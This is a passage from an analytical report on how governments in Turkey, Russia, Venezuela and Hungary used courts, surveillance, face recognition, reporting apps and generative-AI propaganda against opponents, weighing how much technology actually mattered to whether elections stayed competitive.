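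Özel left the CHP and in July founded the New Party with about 90 other lawmakers. It is now the largest opposition party in parliament, but he admits it may not meet the conditions for new parties to run in the next election, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish opposition leader keeps pushing for early election*. Özel also faces a corruption indictment, and the AKP and its main ally have enough seats to lift his immunity.

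If İmamoğlu's ban becomes final, Istanbul's city council could elect a new mayor, and The National notes that a divided opposition might lose the post to Erdoğan's coalition. The New Party still prefers İmamoğlu as its presidential candidate, but 12punto's *Özgür Özel'den erken seçim ve cumhurbaşkanı adayı açıklaması* (2026) reports that Özel said in December the party would consider someone else if the ban stood. Voters would then still have an opposition candidate, unless prosecutors also charged the replacement.

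### ByLock: guilt by app

Turkish courts had earlier used digital records to convict far more people. The government blames the failed coup of July 2016 on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. In the crackdown that followed, the authorities detained more than 150,000 people and dismissed about as many public employees, including judges and prosecutors.

Many of the prosecutions relied on ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The authorities identified about 100,000 users, and courts held that only members of Gülen's movement used it. Anyone who had used the app could in principle go to prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, whatever their messages said.

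One of them was Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher who was sentenced to more than six years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights' *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) summarises its judgment in his case. The judges found, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkish courts had punished him without a proper basis in law because they had presumed his intent from his use of the app alone. They also found, by 16 votes to 1, that his trial was unfair, because the courts had withheld the raw data and had not explained how they knew that only members used the app, which anyone could download until early 2016.

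The European court called the problem systemic in its judgment, but a Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in 2024. The European court has since found violations in 2,440 similar cases, according to MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases*. In May 2026 it applied the same reasoning to a man whom Turkish courts had convicted partly on bank, phone and employment records. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) notes that the Turkish government conceded that none of the man's individual acts had been illegal at the time. The dissenting judges thought the court was re-examining evidence that national courts should weigh.

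### The FETÖ-Meter

The armed forces used a scoring system to look for hidden Gülen supporters among their officers. Turkut and Yıldız (2021), in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, describe the FETÖ-Meter, an Excel spreadsheet that a rear admiral designed and that profiled at least 810,000 people. FETÖ is the government's name for Gülen's movement. The spreadsheet drew on data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies. These are some of its criteria:

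| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded ByLock | 4 |
| Donated to an organisation that the government later closed | 3 |
| Has a relative who belonged to such an organisation | 0.15 to 2 |
| Has a relative with an account at Bank Asya, which the government linked to Gülen | 0.001 to 1 |
| Divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Married after a very short engagement | 0.05 |

A score below 1 meant monitoring, 1 to 2 meant an investigation, 2 to 3 meant suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more meant certain dismissal. If the points are simply added together, an officer could lose his job because one relative had belonged to a trade union and another had a bank account.

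Statewatch's *Turkey*, the press release for the study, says the system led to more than 13,000 dismissals. That is probably too high, because the study counts 13,682 military dismissals by emergency decree in total, and officers could also lose their jobs for other reasons. People chose the spreadsheet's criteria and points by hand, and it did not learn from data, so it was closer to a checklist than to artificial intelligence, the term used in the study's foreword. Neither the spreadsheet nor the case against users of the messaging app ByLock, which rested on lists of names, is a documented use of AI.

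### Online speech and the 2023 video

In October 2022 Turkey made it a crime to publicly spread false information about security, public order or health in order to cause fear and in a way that could disturb the peace. The penalty is up to three years in prison. Prosecutors have to decide what is false and which of many false posts to pursue, so they have wide scope to prosecute selectively. The charges against İmamoğlu in the municipality case include publicly spreading misleading information. Turkey has also blocked his usual account on X.

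The law had been in force for more than six months when Erdoğan showed a misleading video at a rally before the May 2023 election. It combined a campaign advertisement for Kılıçdaroğlu with footage of a commander of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), so that the commander seemed to endorse Kılıçdaroğlu. The PKK is an armed group that Turkey and its Western allies list as terrorist. Erdoğan later acknowledged that the video was a montage. Ordinary editing software was enough to join the two real recordings, though commentators often cite the video as a deepfake.

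### What machine reading would add

A language model could search contracts, messages and bank accounts for possible offences much faster than investigators can. Suppose a city signed 10,000 contracts in ten years, and 200 of them broke some rule. Investigators with time to read 500 at random would find about ten of them. A model that read all 10,000 and caught 80 per cent of the violations would find 160. It would also flag some lawful contracts, but people could check everything it flagged before anyone filed charges.

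This is a projection, and it would change less in Turkey than one might expect from the numbers. Prosecutors there have brought enormous cases using secret witnesses and informants, so a shortage of documentary evidence has not stopped them. They still need judges to order detention, hear cases and reject appeals. İmamoğlu told the court in September that his cases had changed judges about 23 times.

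Machine reading of contracts would help an incumbent more where judges are independent. Such judges would throw out a case based on rumour, but they would have to convict a mayor whose contracts broke the law. If the government controlled the prosecutors and had them search only opposition cities' contracts, it could remove its rivals through honest courts. The threat of prosecution might be enough to make some rivals change parties.

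Journalists or opposition parties could use the same tools to expose the bias. They could search the contracts of cities that the governing party runs, provided those cities published them, and report the violations that prosecutors had ignored. Defence lawyers could use AI to search 80,000 pages of evidence, provided the court gave them the files in time.

### The price of prosecution

İmamoğlu's arrest set off Turkey's worst street unrest in over a decade, as AFP reports in The Straits Times' *Turkey opposition slams ruling against Istanbul mayor as 'cowardice'*. The lira briefly lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar that day. In October 2025, when a court dismissed an earlier lawsuit over the CHP congress, share prices rose and the cost of insuring Turkish government debt fell, according to Nazli (2025), in *BEYOND THE BOSPORUS*.

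Voters can punish a government for such methods too. After the election board annulled İmamoğlu's first victory in 2019, he won the rerun by a margin almost sixty times as large. The government is better protected from that reaction if he cannot stand. These consequences have not yet made it stop. The day before the November verdict, the authorities put a trustee in charge of Sözcü, the last major television station sympathetic to the opposition.

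## Russia and Venezuela: how contested elections became ritual

Turkey's government prosecutes its rivals because it could lose to them. By 2019, Levitsky and Way no longer counted Russia or Venezuela as competitive. Incumbents in both countries kept holding elections after votes had stopped deciding who governed. The two governments took steps to shut out their opponents in a different order, and in 2024 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, let an opposition candidate run and lost the vote. Comparing the order of these steps helps to show whether technology caused the opposition's exclusion or only helped to enforce it.

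### Russia: courts before cameras

National electoral competition in Russia faded over several years, so any end date is a matter of judgement. The presidential election of March 2018 is a reasonable choice, because the election commission kept Alexei Navalny, the country's best-known opposition leader, off the ballot, citing an embezzlement conviction. Some local races stayed competitive longer, including those for Moscow's city parliament in 2019.

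| Years | Step | Kind of tool | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | Arrests of protesters; laws on "foreign agents" and "undesirable" organisations | Physical and legal | Before competition ended |
| 2017–18 | Exclusion of Navalny from the presidential race | Legal | Ended it |
| 2019 onwards | Face recognition to find protesters | AI, with police | After |
| 2021 | "Extremist" label for Navalny's organisations | Legal | After |
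| 2022 onwards | Bans on independent media; blocks on social networks and limits on messengers | Legal and digital | After |
| 2024–26 | Bans on anti-war candidates and parties | Legal | After |
| 2025 | Imprisonment of the co-chair of Golos | Legal and physical | After |

In Russia, the sequence began with the 2011 parliamentary election, when the monitoring group Golos publicised evidence of what it said was fraud and opposition protests followed (Reuters, 2025). The government made one concession in 2012, cutting the number of members a party needed from 40,000 to 500. Seven parties were on the ballot in 2011, and 14 in both 2016 and 2021 (Teslova, 2026). The longer ballot did not make United Russia easier to beat, because officials still decided which candidates could stand.

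New laws also made independent political work riskier. A 2012 law labelled groups that took foreign money "foreign agents", a term that suggests spying, and Golos later received the label. A 2015 law let the authorities ban foreign organisations as "undesirable" and punish Russians who worked with them. In 2021 a Moscow court declared Navalny's organisations "extremist", and a new law barred their leaders, staff and donors from running for parliament.

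After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the authorities used such powers against much weaker opponents. They kept Boris Nadezhdin, who campaigned for peace, out of the 2024 presidential race over alleged irregularities in his supporters' signatures. A year later, the Supreme Court dissolved the party that had nominated him, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Supreme Court Disbands Civic Initiative Party* (2025). In St Petersburg, officials rejected all 83 people who applied to run as municipal council candidates for Yabloko, Russia's oldest liberal party, according to The Moscow Times' *All Yabloko Candidates Barred From Running in St. Petersburg Local Elections* (2024).

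Golos, a national election watchdog, closed in July 2025, 14 months before Russia's next parliamentary election. A judge had sentenced its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, to five years in prison for alleged work with an "undesirable" network of election monitors. Golos said it was closing because the verdict exposed everyone involved to prosecution, even people who had only asked it for legal advice (Russian Election Monitor, *Election watchdog 'Golos' announced shutdown*, 2025).

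The government restricted communication in stages too. A 2019 law made internet providers install filtering equipment that the state controls. During the 2021 election, Apple and Google removed Navalny's app under official pressure. The app told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating United Russia in their district. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022. In 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram and required shops to sell new phones with Max, a state-backed messenger, already installed. The government used all of these digital tools after it had excluded its strongest challenger.

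### The ban on Yabloko

The election commission registered Yabloko's national list of candidates on 29 July 2026. Rodina, a small pro-Kremlin party, sued on 7 August, and the Supreme Court cancelled the list three days later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Supreme Court Bars Pro-Peace Party from Elections* (2026).

Yabloko was unlikely to win seats from its list. AFP's *Russia blocks only anti-war party from elections* (2026) notes that it had won none since 2003 and that a poll earlier in the year put it at 3 per cent, below the 5 per cent threshold. But it was the only registered party that called for an immediate ceasefire, so its result would have been an official count of votes for peace, and even a modest one might have embarrassed the government.

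Russia's Supreme Court gave alleged copyright violations as its main reason for barring the Yabloko party from State Duma elections. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Supreme Court Bars Yabloko Party From State Duma Elections* (2026), the disputed material included song lyrics, film footage, photographs and ChatGPT-generated images. The court also accepted claims of foreign funding, which Yabloko denied, and of overspending.

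Generative AI therefore played a part in closing the 2026 election, because the court held it against the opposition. The rule is easy to enforce selectively, since few campaigns can be sure they hold the rights to every image and phrase they use. The election commission's chairwoman, Ella Pamfilova, said it had had no grounds to reject the list in July, yet in August the commission told the court that the violations were obvious, according to TASS's *Central Election Commission, prosecutor back Supreme Court ruling to squash Yabloko appeal*. The court rejected Yabloko's appeal on 17 August after refusing all ten of its requests to submit more evidence, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Supreme Court rejects anti-war party’s appeal against election ban* (2026) reports.

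### Face recognition against activists

Face recognition is the clearest documented use of AI in either country. In 2017 Moscow announced a network of 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them connected to recognition software. Reuters later reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021, according to beSpacific's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*.

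It is harder to say how many of those arrests depended on AI. Reuters found that officials had used footage from the city's cameras in most cases involving surveillance, and that a recognition algorithm was directly mentioned in several. But an officer can also recognise someone in a video without software. The courts accepted the evidence whatever its source, and about 90 per cent of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed.

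Police also began to stop people before they could protest. In May 2022 they stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, in a Moscow metro station as he headed to an anti-war demonstration. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* reports that officers told him the facial recognition system had flagged him for his political activism. Just over a week earlier, he had stood alone in a square with a home-made peace poster.

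OVD-Info, a Russian group that helps detained protesters, counted 141 preventive detentions of this kind in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. It recorded more than 19,000 anti-war detentions that year, so these were less than 1 per cent of the total. The count leaves out people who stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them, and nobody has measured how many did.

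Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) used leaked Kremlin documents to show that the Russian state was still funding AI surveillance to look for "disloyal" people. They also reported that police used face recognition to arrest people who had attended Navalny's funeral in March 2024.

### Venezuela: the legislature first, the count last

Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in December 2015. The government still controlled the presidency, the courts and the electoral authority, and used them to strip the new parliament of its power.

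| Years | Step | Kind of tool | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Court rulings against parliament; a halt to the recall petition against Maduro | Legal | Before competition ended |
| 2017 | A Constituent Assembly with power to replace parliament | Legal | Before |
| 2018 | A presidential election without the main opposition parties | Legal | Ended it |
| 2023–24 | The ban on María Corina Machado; court takeovers of parties | Legal | During a partial reopening |
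| July–August 2024 | A declared result without published figures, which the top court upheld | Legal | Ended it again |
| July 2024 onwards | Mass arrests | Physical | After |
| July 2024 onwards | Reports on protesters through VenApp | Digital | After |

The Constituent Assembly was supposed to write a new constitution but never did. Instead, it assumed powers that let it take parliament's place, as la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) recounts. Delcy Rodríguez, who now governs Venezuela, was president of the Assembly.

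Competition partly returned because the government wanted relief from sanctions. In October 2023 it signed an agreement with the opposition in Barbados that promised freer elections, and the United States temporarily lifted its main oil sanctions. Days later, Machado won the opposition's primary with more than 92 per cent of the vote. The Supreme Tribunal, Venezuela's top court, upheld a 15-year ban on her holding public office, according to the *Rapport de la mission internationale indépendante d’établissement des faits* (2024) of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Venezuela. The tribunal had also put loyal committees in charge of 12 of the 38 parties in the race.

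The opposition could not register Machado's first replacement, Corina Yoris, but the authorities accepted its next choice, the retired diplomat Edmundo González. This was a serious misjudgement, because Machado campaigned for him and her supporters could vote for him instead. The authorities arrested at least 121 people in connection with the opposition's campaign, including some who had only supplied food, transport or a place to stay. González still won about two-thirds of the votes on the tally sheets that opposition witnesses collected.

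By 2026 Russia had made that outcome much less likely by removing the candidates who might attract a protest vote and the main group that could expose a false count. Venezuela banned its most popular challenger but left a substitute on the ballot, and party witnesses still had a legal right to copies of the results.

### VenApp and the arrests

The electoral council declared Maduro the winner, and protests broke out across the country. The authorities responded with Operation Tun Tun, or "knock knock", in which security forces arrested protesters and critics at home. Twenty-five people died during the protests, 24 of them from gunshot wounds. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Venezuela's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025) describes how officials acknowledged more than 2,220 detentions and courts held mass hearings by video, including one for 103 defendants.

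Maduro urged citizens to report protesters through VenApp. DFRLab's *How the Venezuelan regime weaponized video and messaging apps to persecute dissidents* (2024) traces the app to the ruling party, which first used it internally for a campaign in 2022. People could later use it to report power cuts and other public service failures. After the 2024 vote, an update let users report demonstrators and opposition election witnesses and give their addresses.

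Reports through VenApp cannot have led to most of the early arrests. Maduro began promoting the app's new reporting function on 30 or 31 July, and the attorney general said on 31 July that officers had arrested 1,062 people. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores that day. Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2024) points out that it still worked on phones that already had it. Maduro's supporters also shared the installation file on Telegram, and they could send names through WhatsApp or a hotline.

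The UN mission found that security forces identified most victims of Operation Tun Tun through videos, photographs or informants close to the government. People can do this without AI. VenApp made informing easier, but the government already had neighbours willing to inform, officers to make the arrests and judges to approve them.

### Whether technology closed the elections

In both countries, courts and election officials had excluded the main challengers before police made much use of face recognition or a reporting app. Venezuela's government ended electoral competition twice without any documented use of AI, so AI was not necessary to end it. AI is also an unlikely cause in Russia, because the exclusions came first.

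Technology may still have helped keep elections uncompetitive. Russia's 2011 protests showed that a falsified result could bring crowds onto the streets, and face recognition makes it harder for experienced activists to organise another such protest. The country's heavy police presence, long prison sentences and wartime laws have the same effect, and the available figures do not show how much each contributes.

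### What the elections still did for the rulers

The September 2026 election gave United Russia 355 of the 450 seats in parliament, a record and more than enough to change the constitution. Gudkov, the exiled opposition politician, told the Kyiv Independent that the Kremlin had set a record for fraud to show that campaigning for anti-war candidates was useless. He thinks it also wanted to prepare the public for a longer war and perhaps further mobilisation.

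Roman Udot, the former Golos leader, thinks the election failed because the system is meant to fabricate results that people will believe, and people no longer believe them. Both men could be right if, as Simpser argues, even blatant fraud can show strength.

The ritual also gave Russians who opposed the war a date and a reason to gather. About 500 people came to the Supreme Court for the first Yabloko hearing, and police detained more than 85 at the appeal. Maxim Kats, an exiled opposition politician, says opposition candidates probably won several districts in large cities before officials rewrote the results. If he is right, the Kremlin had to falsify results even after choosing who could appear on the national ballot.

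The election did Maduro more harm. Holding it had brought him relief from sanctions, but it also gave the opposition a reason to unite and to train 90,000 party representatives to collect proof of his defeat. Dozens of countries and international organisations demanded the tally sheets. His government expelled the diplomats of seven Latin American countries, and the United States imposed new sanctions on his allies.

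Venezuela's government returned to safer elections in 2025, when most of the opposition refused to take part. The ruling alliance won 256 of the 285 seats in parliament, but the vote was poor evidence of public support. The electoral council put turnout at 42.6 per cent of "active voters", an undefined group smaller than the full electorate. Opposition parties and independent analysts estimated turnout at between 12 and 26 per cent.

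### Venezuela after Maduro

Maduro kept power despite proof of the real result. The Supreme Tribunal confirmed him as the winner in August 2024 without giving reasons, and González fled to Spain in September after a court issued a warrant for his arrest. Maduro stayed in office until US forces captured him in Caracas on 3 January 2026.

The United States is holding Maduro for trial on drug-trafficking charges but left his party in government. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports that the Supreme Tribunal ordered his vice-president, Rodríguez, to take over, and that she did so on 5 January. Foreign force removed the president whom voters had rejected without installing the man they had chosen.

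Rodríguez has released prisoners, introduced an amnesty law and closed a notorious detention centre, and opposition groups have more freedom to organise. But UN investigators said in September that these changes were partial and reversible, and that hundreds of people were still detained for political reasons, according to Reuters' *Rights abuses persist in Venezuela despite Maduro's removal, UN experts say*. The investigators also said the American intervention breached international law.

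By early December 2026, Venezuela still had no date for a presidential election. Rodríguez says the country must first meet a series of objectives. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that her government has been negotiating since August on a plan to hold regional elections before the presidential one, a sequence Machado rejects. Machado returned to Venezuela in October and wants a presidential vote in 2027.

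The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) describes the sequence Washington wants. Venezuela would replace the members of the Supreme Tribunal by the end of the year and those of the electoral council soon afterwards. These two institutions kept Machado off the ballot and declared Maduro the winner. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, starting a six-month period for calling an election. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026) reports that on 3 December Jorge Rodríguez, the president of parliament and Delcy Rodríguez's brother, promised to recognise the result of any election held under the constitution. In 2024 he had insisted that Maduro was the indisputable winner and called for González's arrest.

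## Hungary: an entrenched incumbent loses

Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 until they lost the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, who had broken with Fidesz two years earlier. Unlike the governments of Russia and Venezuela, Fidesz let its strongest rival run, and officials counted the votes honestly. Fidesz relied instead on electoral rules, media and public money that favoured it, and used a great deal of generative AI in its 2026 campaign.

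### Electoral rules that favour the largest party

Hungarian voters elect 106 of parliament's 199 members in single-member districts and 93 from national party lists. The list seats partly compensate parties for votes cast for losing district candidates. Fidesz's 2011 electoral law extended this compensation to winners, a rule that *Túljutalmazott győztes* (2024), a Hungarian journal article, describes as unique in Europe.

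Suppose the three candidates in a district get 25,000, 20,000 and 5,000 votes. The losing parties add their 20,000 and 5,000 votes to their national list totals. The winning party already has the seat, but it also adds the 4,999 votes it did not need to beat the runner-up.

| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | District seats | List seats | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 96 | 37 | 67% |
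| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 91 | 42 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 87 | 48 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 71% |

In all four elections the winner took at least 133 seats, the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. That majority can also amend "cardinal laws", which cover subjects such as the electoral system. Fidesz used this power to write the district boundaries into a cardinal law and to choose constitutional judges, prosecutors and media regulators, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. This was entrenchment in the strict sense, because a new government with an ordinary majority could not have undone it.

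In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the districts. Budapest, where the opposition was strong, lost two seats, and the surrounding county of Pest gained two. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, accepts that people had moved and the old districts had become too unequal. But no independent body drew the new ones, and in 20 of them the number of voters still differed from the average by more than 10 per cent.

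### Media, public money and personal data

Pro-government outlets made up more than 80 per cent of Hungary's traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint report by six Hungarian civil society groups. In news programmes on M1, a state television channel, the government received about 43 per cent of the airtime that ODIHR monitored and Fidesz another 22 per cent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza received 29 per cent, and most of that coverage was negative.

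Since 2018, government messages had been exempt from the campaign rules that bind parties. Orbán wrote to voters about the war in Ukraine on official letterhead, and the state energy company put up billboards about energy security, one of Fidesz's main themes. The government also held a national consultation on tax rises that it claimed Tisza was planning. In June 2025 parliament abolished the limits on campaign spending.

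The government also used personal data that people had given it for other purposes. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the government had sent political messages to people who had given their contact details when registering for COVID-19 vaccination. In 2026 ODIHR again found the government writing to people who had signed up for public programmes, and the messages largely echoed Fidesz's on security. By 9 April the data protection authority had received 34 complaints about government bodies campaigning in this way. Sending such messages requires a contact list but no AI, and ODIHR does not describe any use of the data to predict how people would vote.

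### The AI campaign

Fidesz had dominated social media through paid advertising. It lost that advantage when Google and then Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union, saying that a new EU regulation was too burdensome. Fourteen Fidesz candidates still ran 181 advertisements on Facebook in the first 25 days of January 2026, and the platform later removed only 19 as political.

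But the party mostly switched to unpaid posts, many of them made with AI. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary's upcoming election* (2026) reports that most of the AI material spread through the Digital Civic Circles, a network of Facebook groups for Fidesz supporters. The organisers encouraged members to comment on and share posts.

| Material | Who published or spread it |
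|---|---|
| Video of a girl asking after her father, followed by his execution in a war | Fidesz's official Facebook account, with an AI label |
| Video of Magyar taking a late-night call from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | Orbán's official Facebook account, with an AI label |
| Comic book and posters showing Magyar as a two-faced servant of von der Leyen | Fidesz, including at bus stops and on billboards |
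| Videos attacking the opposition or imitating news reports | Anonymous TikTok accounts |

The first two videos are the clearest cases of an incumbent using generative AI, because Fidesz and Orbán published them under their own names. It is harder to say who was behind the anonymous accounts. Investigators suspected Russian involvement in some of the online attacks on Tisza. TikTok removed a network of 107 fake accounts based in Hungary that criticised Tisza, and another of 45 based in Ukraine that criticised Orbán and other European politicians. These figures do not show how much of the accounts' content was made with AI.

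AI made it cheaper for Fidesz to produce posts, but the party had trouble getting people to watch them and no longer had an easy way to buy an audience. Its politicians posted twice as much as Tisza's, but Political Capital reports that Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. If both figures are totals, an average Tisza post reached four to six times as many people as a Fidesz one. Tisza used little AI and relied on videos of Magyar's rallies and material made by supporters.

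### The result

Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the list vote, Fidesz 38.61 per cent and Mi Hazánk, a far-right party, 5.63 per cent, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Tisza took 141 seats, Fidesz 52 and Mi Hazánk six.

Other figures still circulate. BTA's *Tisza Party Wins Hungary Election with Constitutional Majority* (2026) gave Tisza 138 seats when officials had processed 97 per cent of the polling station records. Votes cast away from home and at Hungarian embassies then overturned Fidesz's lead in three districts. Reports that Tisza won over 55 per cent refer to votes cast inside Hungary. *The Hungarian polls final update* (2026) estimates that share at 55.65 per cent, against 36.40 per cent for Fidesz. The domestic and official figures differ mainly because of postal voters, who are citizens without an address in Hungary and about 84 per cent of whom chose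 Fidesz.

Fidesz's electoral rules now favored its opponent, Tisza. If the three parties had shared all 199 seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have won about 109, Fidesz 79 and Mi Hazánk 11. Tisza won 32 more seats than its proportional share because it took 96 of the 106 districts, including every one in Budapest.

The compensation votes had a smaller and more complicated effect. With list votes alone, Tisza would have won about 51 of the 93 list seats. Fidesz had lost 96 districts, so compensation for losers helped it heavily and would have cut Tisza's list seats to about 39. Compensation for winners then gave Tisza six more, according to *A Tisza átalakítaná a választási rendszert* (2026) in Origo, an outlet close to Fidesz, which brought its list seats to 45. Without those six, Tisza would still have had 135 seats in total, enough for a two-thirds majority. Fidesz had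 needed compensation votes for its own two-thirds majority in 2022, according to a Hungarian analysis summarised in Ground News' *Two-Thirds of Tisza Did Not Need the Winner's Compensation*.

The rules had protected Fidesz only while it was the largest party. Once enough voters left, the rules magnified its defeat, as a district map can when it spreads a party's supporters too thinly. They also gave Tisza the power to dismantle what Fidesz had built. If Tisza had won only 109 seats, Magyar could have formed a government, but he would have needed Fidesz's votes to change any cardinal law.

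### Why Fidesz lost

Hungary was already in the EU and already counted votes honestly in 2022, when Fidesz won 54 per cent of the vote. These conditions made it possible for the party to lose, but they cannot by themselves explain why its share fell by more than 15 points four years later.

The economy is a better explanation. Prices had risen very fast, growth had stalled and public services were getting worse. Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026) cites polls in which voters cared most about domestic issues, such as the cost of living and healthcare. Fidesz, however, campaigned mostly on the war in Ukraine. Its claim to defend families had also lost credibility in 2024, when Hungarians learned that the president had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse in a children's home.

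Magyar gave discontented voters an alternative. He was a Fidesz insider who had been married to Orbán's justice minister. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report written for pro-democracy activists, argues that he won over former Fidesz voters by saying that the party had betrayed them, without asking them to apologise for supporting it. By 2025, more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to. If huge majorities discourage opponents, as Simpser argues, Fidesz had lost that protection a year before the vote.

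Tisza also had an unusually large local organisation, with more than 2,500 groups, called "Tisza islands", and about 50,000 volunteers. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages. These efforts helped the party reach people who saw mostly pro-government media. Several older opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. Only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990.

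Turnout reached a record 79.56 per cent, about nine points higher than in 2022, but most of Fidesz's decline must have come from people who had voted for it before. If everyone who voted for Fidesz in 2022 had done so again and every additional voter had opposed it, its share would have fallen from 54 to about 48 per cent. It fell to under 39. This calculation leaves out the small effect of older voters dying and younger ones replacing them.

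The EU contributed to Fidesz's defeat by withholding billions of euros over concerns about corruption and the rule of law, which added to Hungary's economic trouble. Its advertising regulation also led the platforms to end the paid campaigns that Fidesz had relied on. But the EU released about €10.2 billion to Orbán's government in 2023, and Hungary's membership had not kept Fidesz from entrenching itself.

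Without an honest count, Orbán might have stayed in power despite all of this. International observers rated voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited and found almost no serious problems in the count. Officials counted paper ballots by hand, and *OSCE ODIHR Election Observation Mission to Hungary* (Fry, 2026), a Canadian politician's account of observing the vote, describes a team counting them four times. Orbán conceded on election night. During the campaign, however, ODIHR received credible reports of vote buying and of pressure on poor and Roma voters through public jobs and social services.

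### Did the AI campaign fail?

*Breaking the Spell* calls the AI campaign a flop but infers this from the election result. ODIHR and the Hungarian monitoring groups tracked posts, fake accounts and complaints, but did not measure whether the videos changed anyone's opinion.

Fidesz's defeat rules out only a very large effect from the AI material. The party finished 14.6 points behind Tisza, so drawing level would have required another 7.3 per cent of voters to switch from Tisza. The AI material could have gained or lost Fidesz two points without changing the outcome. Polls do not isolate the effect either. Global Voices cites one from about the start of April that put Tisza 23 points ahead, by 58 per cent to 35, and Tisza's lead within Hungary on election day was about 19 points. Fidesz may have recovered slightly, but the difference is small enough to be polling error, and many other things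 happened in those two weeks.

The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign. Zsófia Fülöp of Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, told the BBC that only the massive use of AI was new, not the stories Fidesz told with it. Voters heard the same warnings about war on television, on billboards and in letters from the prime minister. A randomised experiment could have isolated the effect of the videos.

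Hungary is also a poor test of the most persuasive kind of AI. In the experiments, chatbots persuaded people most when they answered objections with facts. Fidesz instead published videos, which couldn't respond to viewers. The videos were meant to frighten people, and the party distributed many of them in groups whose members already supported it. A chatbot that talked to undecided voters might have done better.

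In Hungary, heavy AI propaganda, backed by most of the country's media, was not enough to save an unpopular government when the opposition could campaign and officials counted the votes honestly. Such propaganda could still decide a close election, where it would need to shift far fewer votes.

### The rules since the election

By late November 2026, seven months after the election, Tisza had not introduced a bill to change the electoral system. In July its deputy parliamentary leader, Márton Melléthei-Barna, promised a more proportional system within two years that would make a two-thirds majority for one party unlikely, according to Topky's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena*. Magyar then said that the party was still discussing the plan and any change would follow a new constitution, at the earliest in a year and a half to two years. He accepts that the current system is not proportional enough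 but thinks a fully proportional one would make Hungary ungovernable. Sereg (2026) adds in *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit* that Magyar would not rule out two-thirds majorities in future.

Infostart's *Új választási szabályokról beszélt a Tisza Párt frakcióvezető-helyettese* (2026) reports that Melléthei-Barna gave more detail at a conference in November. He would abolish the compensation for winners and replace postal voting with voting in person at offices abroad. Both changes can be defended on principle, though ending postal voting would also make voting harder for postal voters, who overwhelmingly support Fidesz. He also wants to reduce the number of subjects that require a two-thirds majority, so that a government with fewer seats could still govern. He said the electoral bill might not have to wait for the new constitution.

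Tisza has used its majority much faster in other areas. It ended the state of emergency that had let Orbán rule by decree, and introduced bills to make public broadcasting independent and to abolish an office that had targeted critics of the government. It also limited prime ministers to eight years in office and members of parliament to twelve, counting all terms since 1990. The limits apply to Magyar too, but for now they affect Fidesz most, and they bar Orbán from returning as prime minister even if voters want him back.

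In July, parliament amended the constitution to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office. *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026) notes that Hungary already had a procedure for removing a president, but it required the agreement of the Constitutional Court, which Fidesz had filled with its own appointees. The same amendment removed the court's president and four other judges. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised Sulyok's removal, and Human Rights Watch objected that the government had allowed only five days for consultation.

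The next regular election is due in 2030, so Magyar's timetable would still leave time for new rules. Until parliament passes them, Tisza has the same incentive Fidesz had to keep the system, as long as it expects to remain the largest party.

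## Cross-national data: do digital tools help incumbents survive?

Orbán's defeat and Maduro's survival after losing the vote are each a single case. To find out whether technology generally helps incumbents, researchers compare many countries over many years. They first need to know how often incumbents lose without digital tools, because many governments that buy them would have won the next election anyway.

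### How often incumbents lose and how long regimes last

The most relevant defeat rates come from Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, which covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024. In each election, a leader or party that was already eroding democracy sought re-election. These incumbents lost far more often in countries that were still democracies than in autocracies. The data exclude incumbents who were not eroding democracy.

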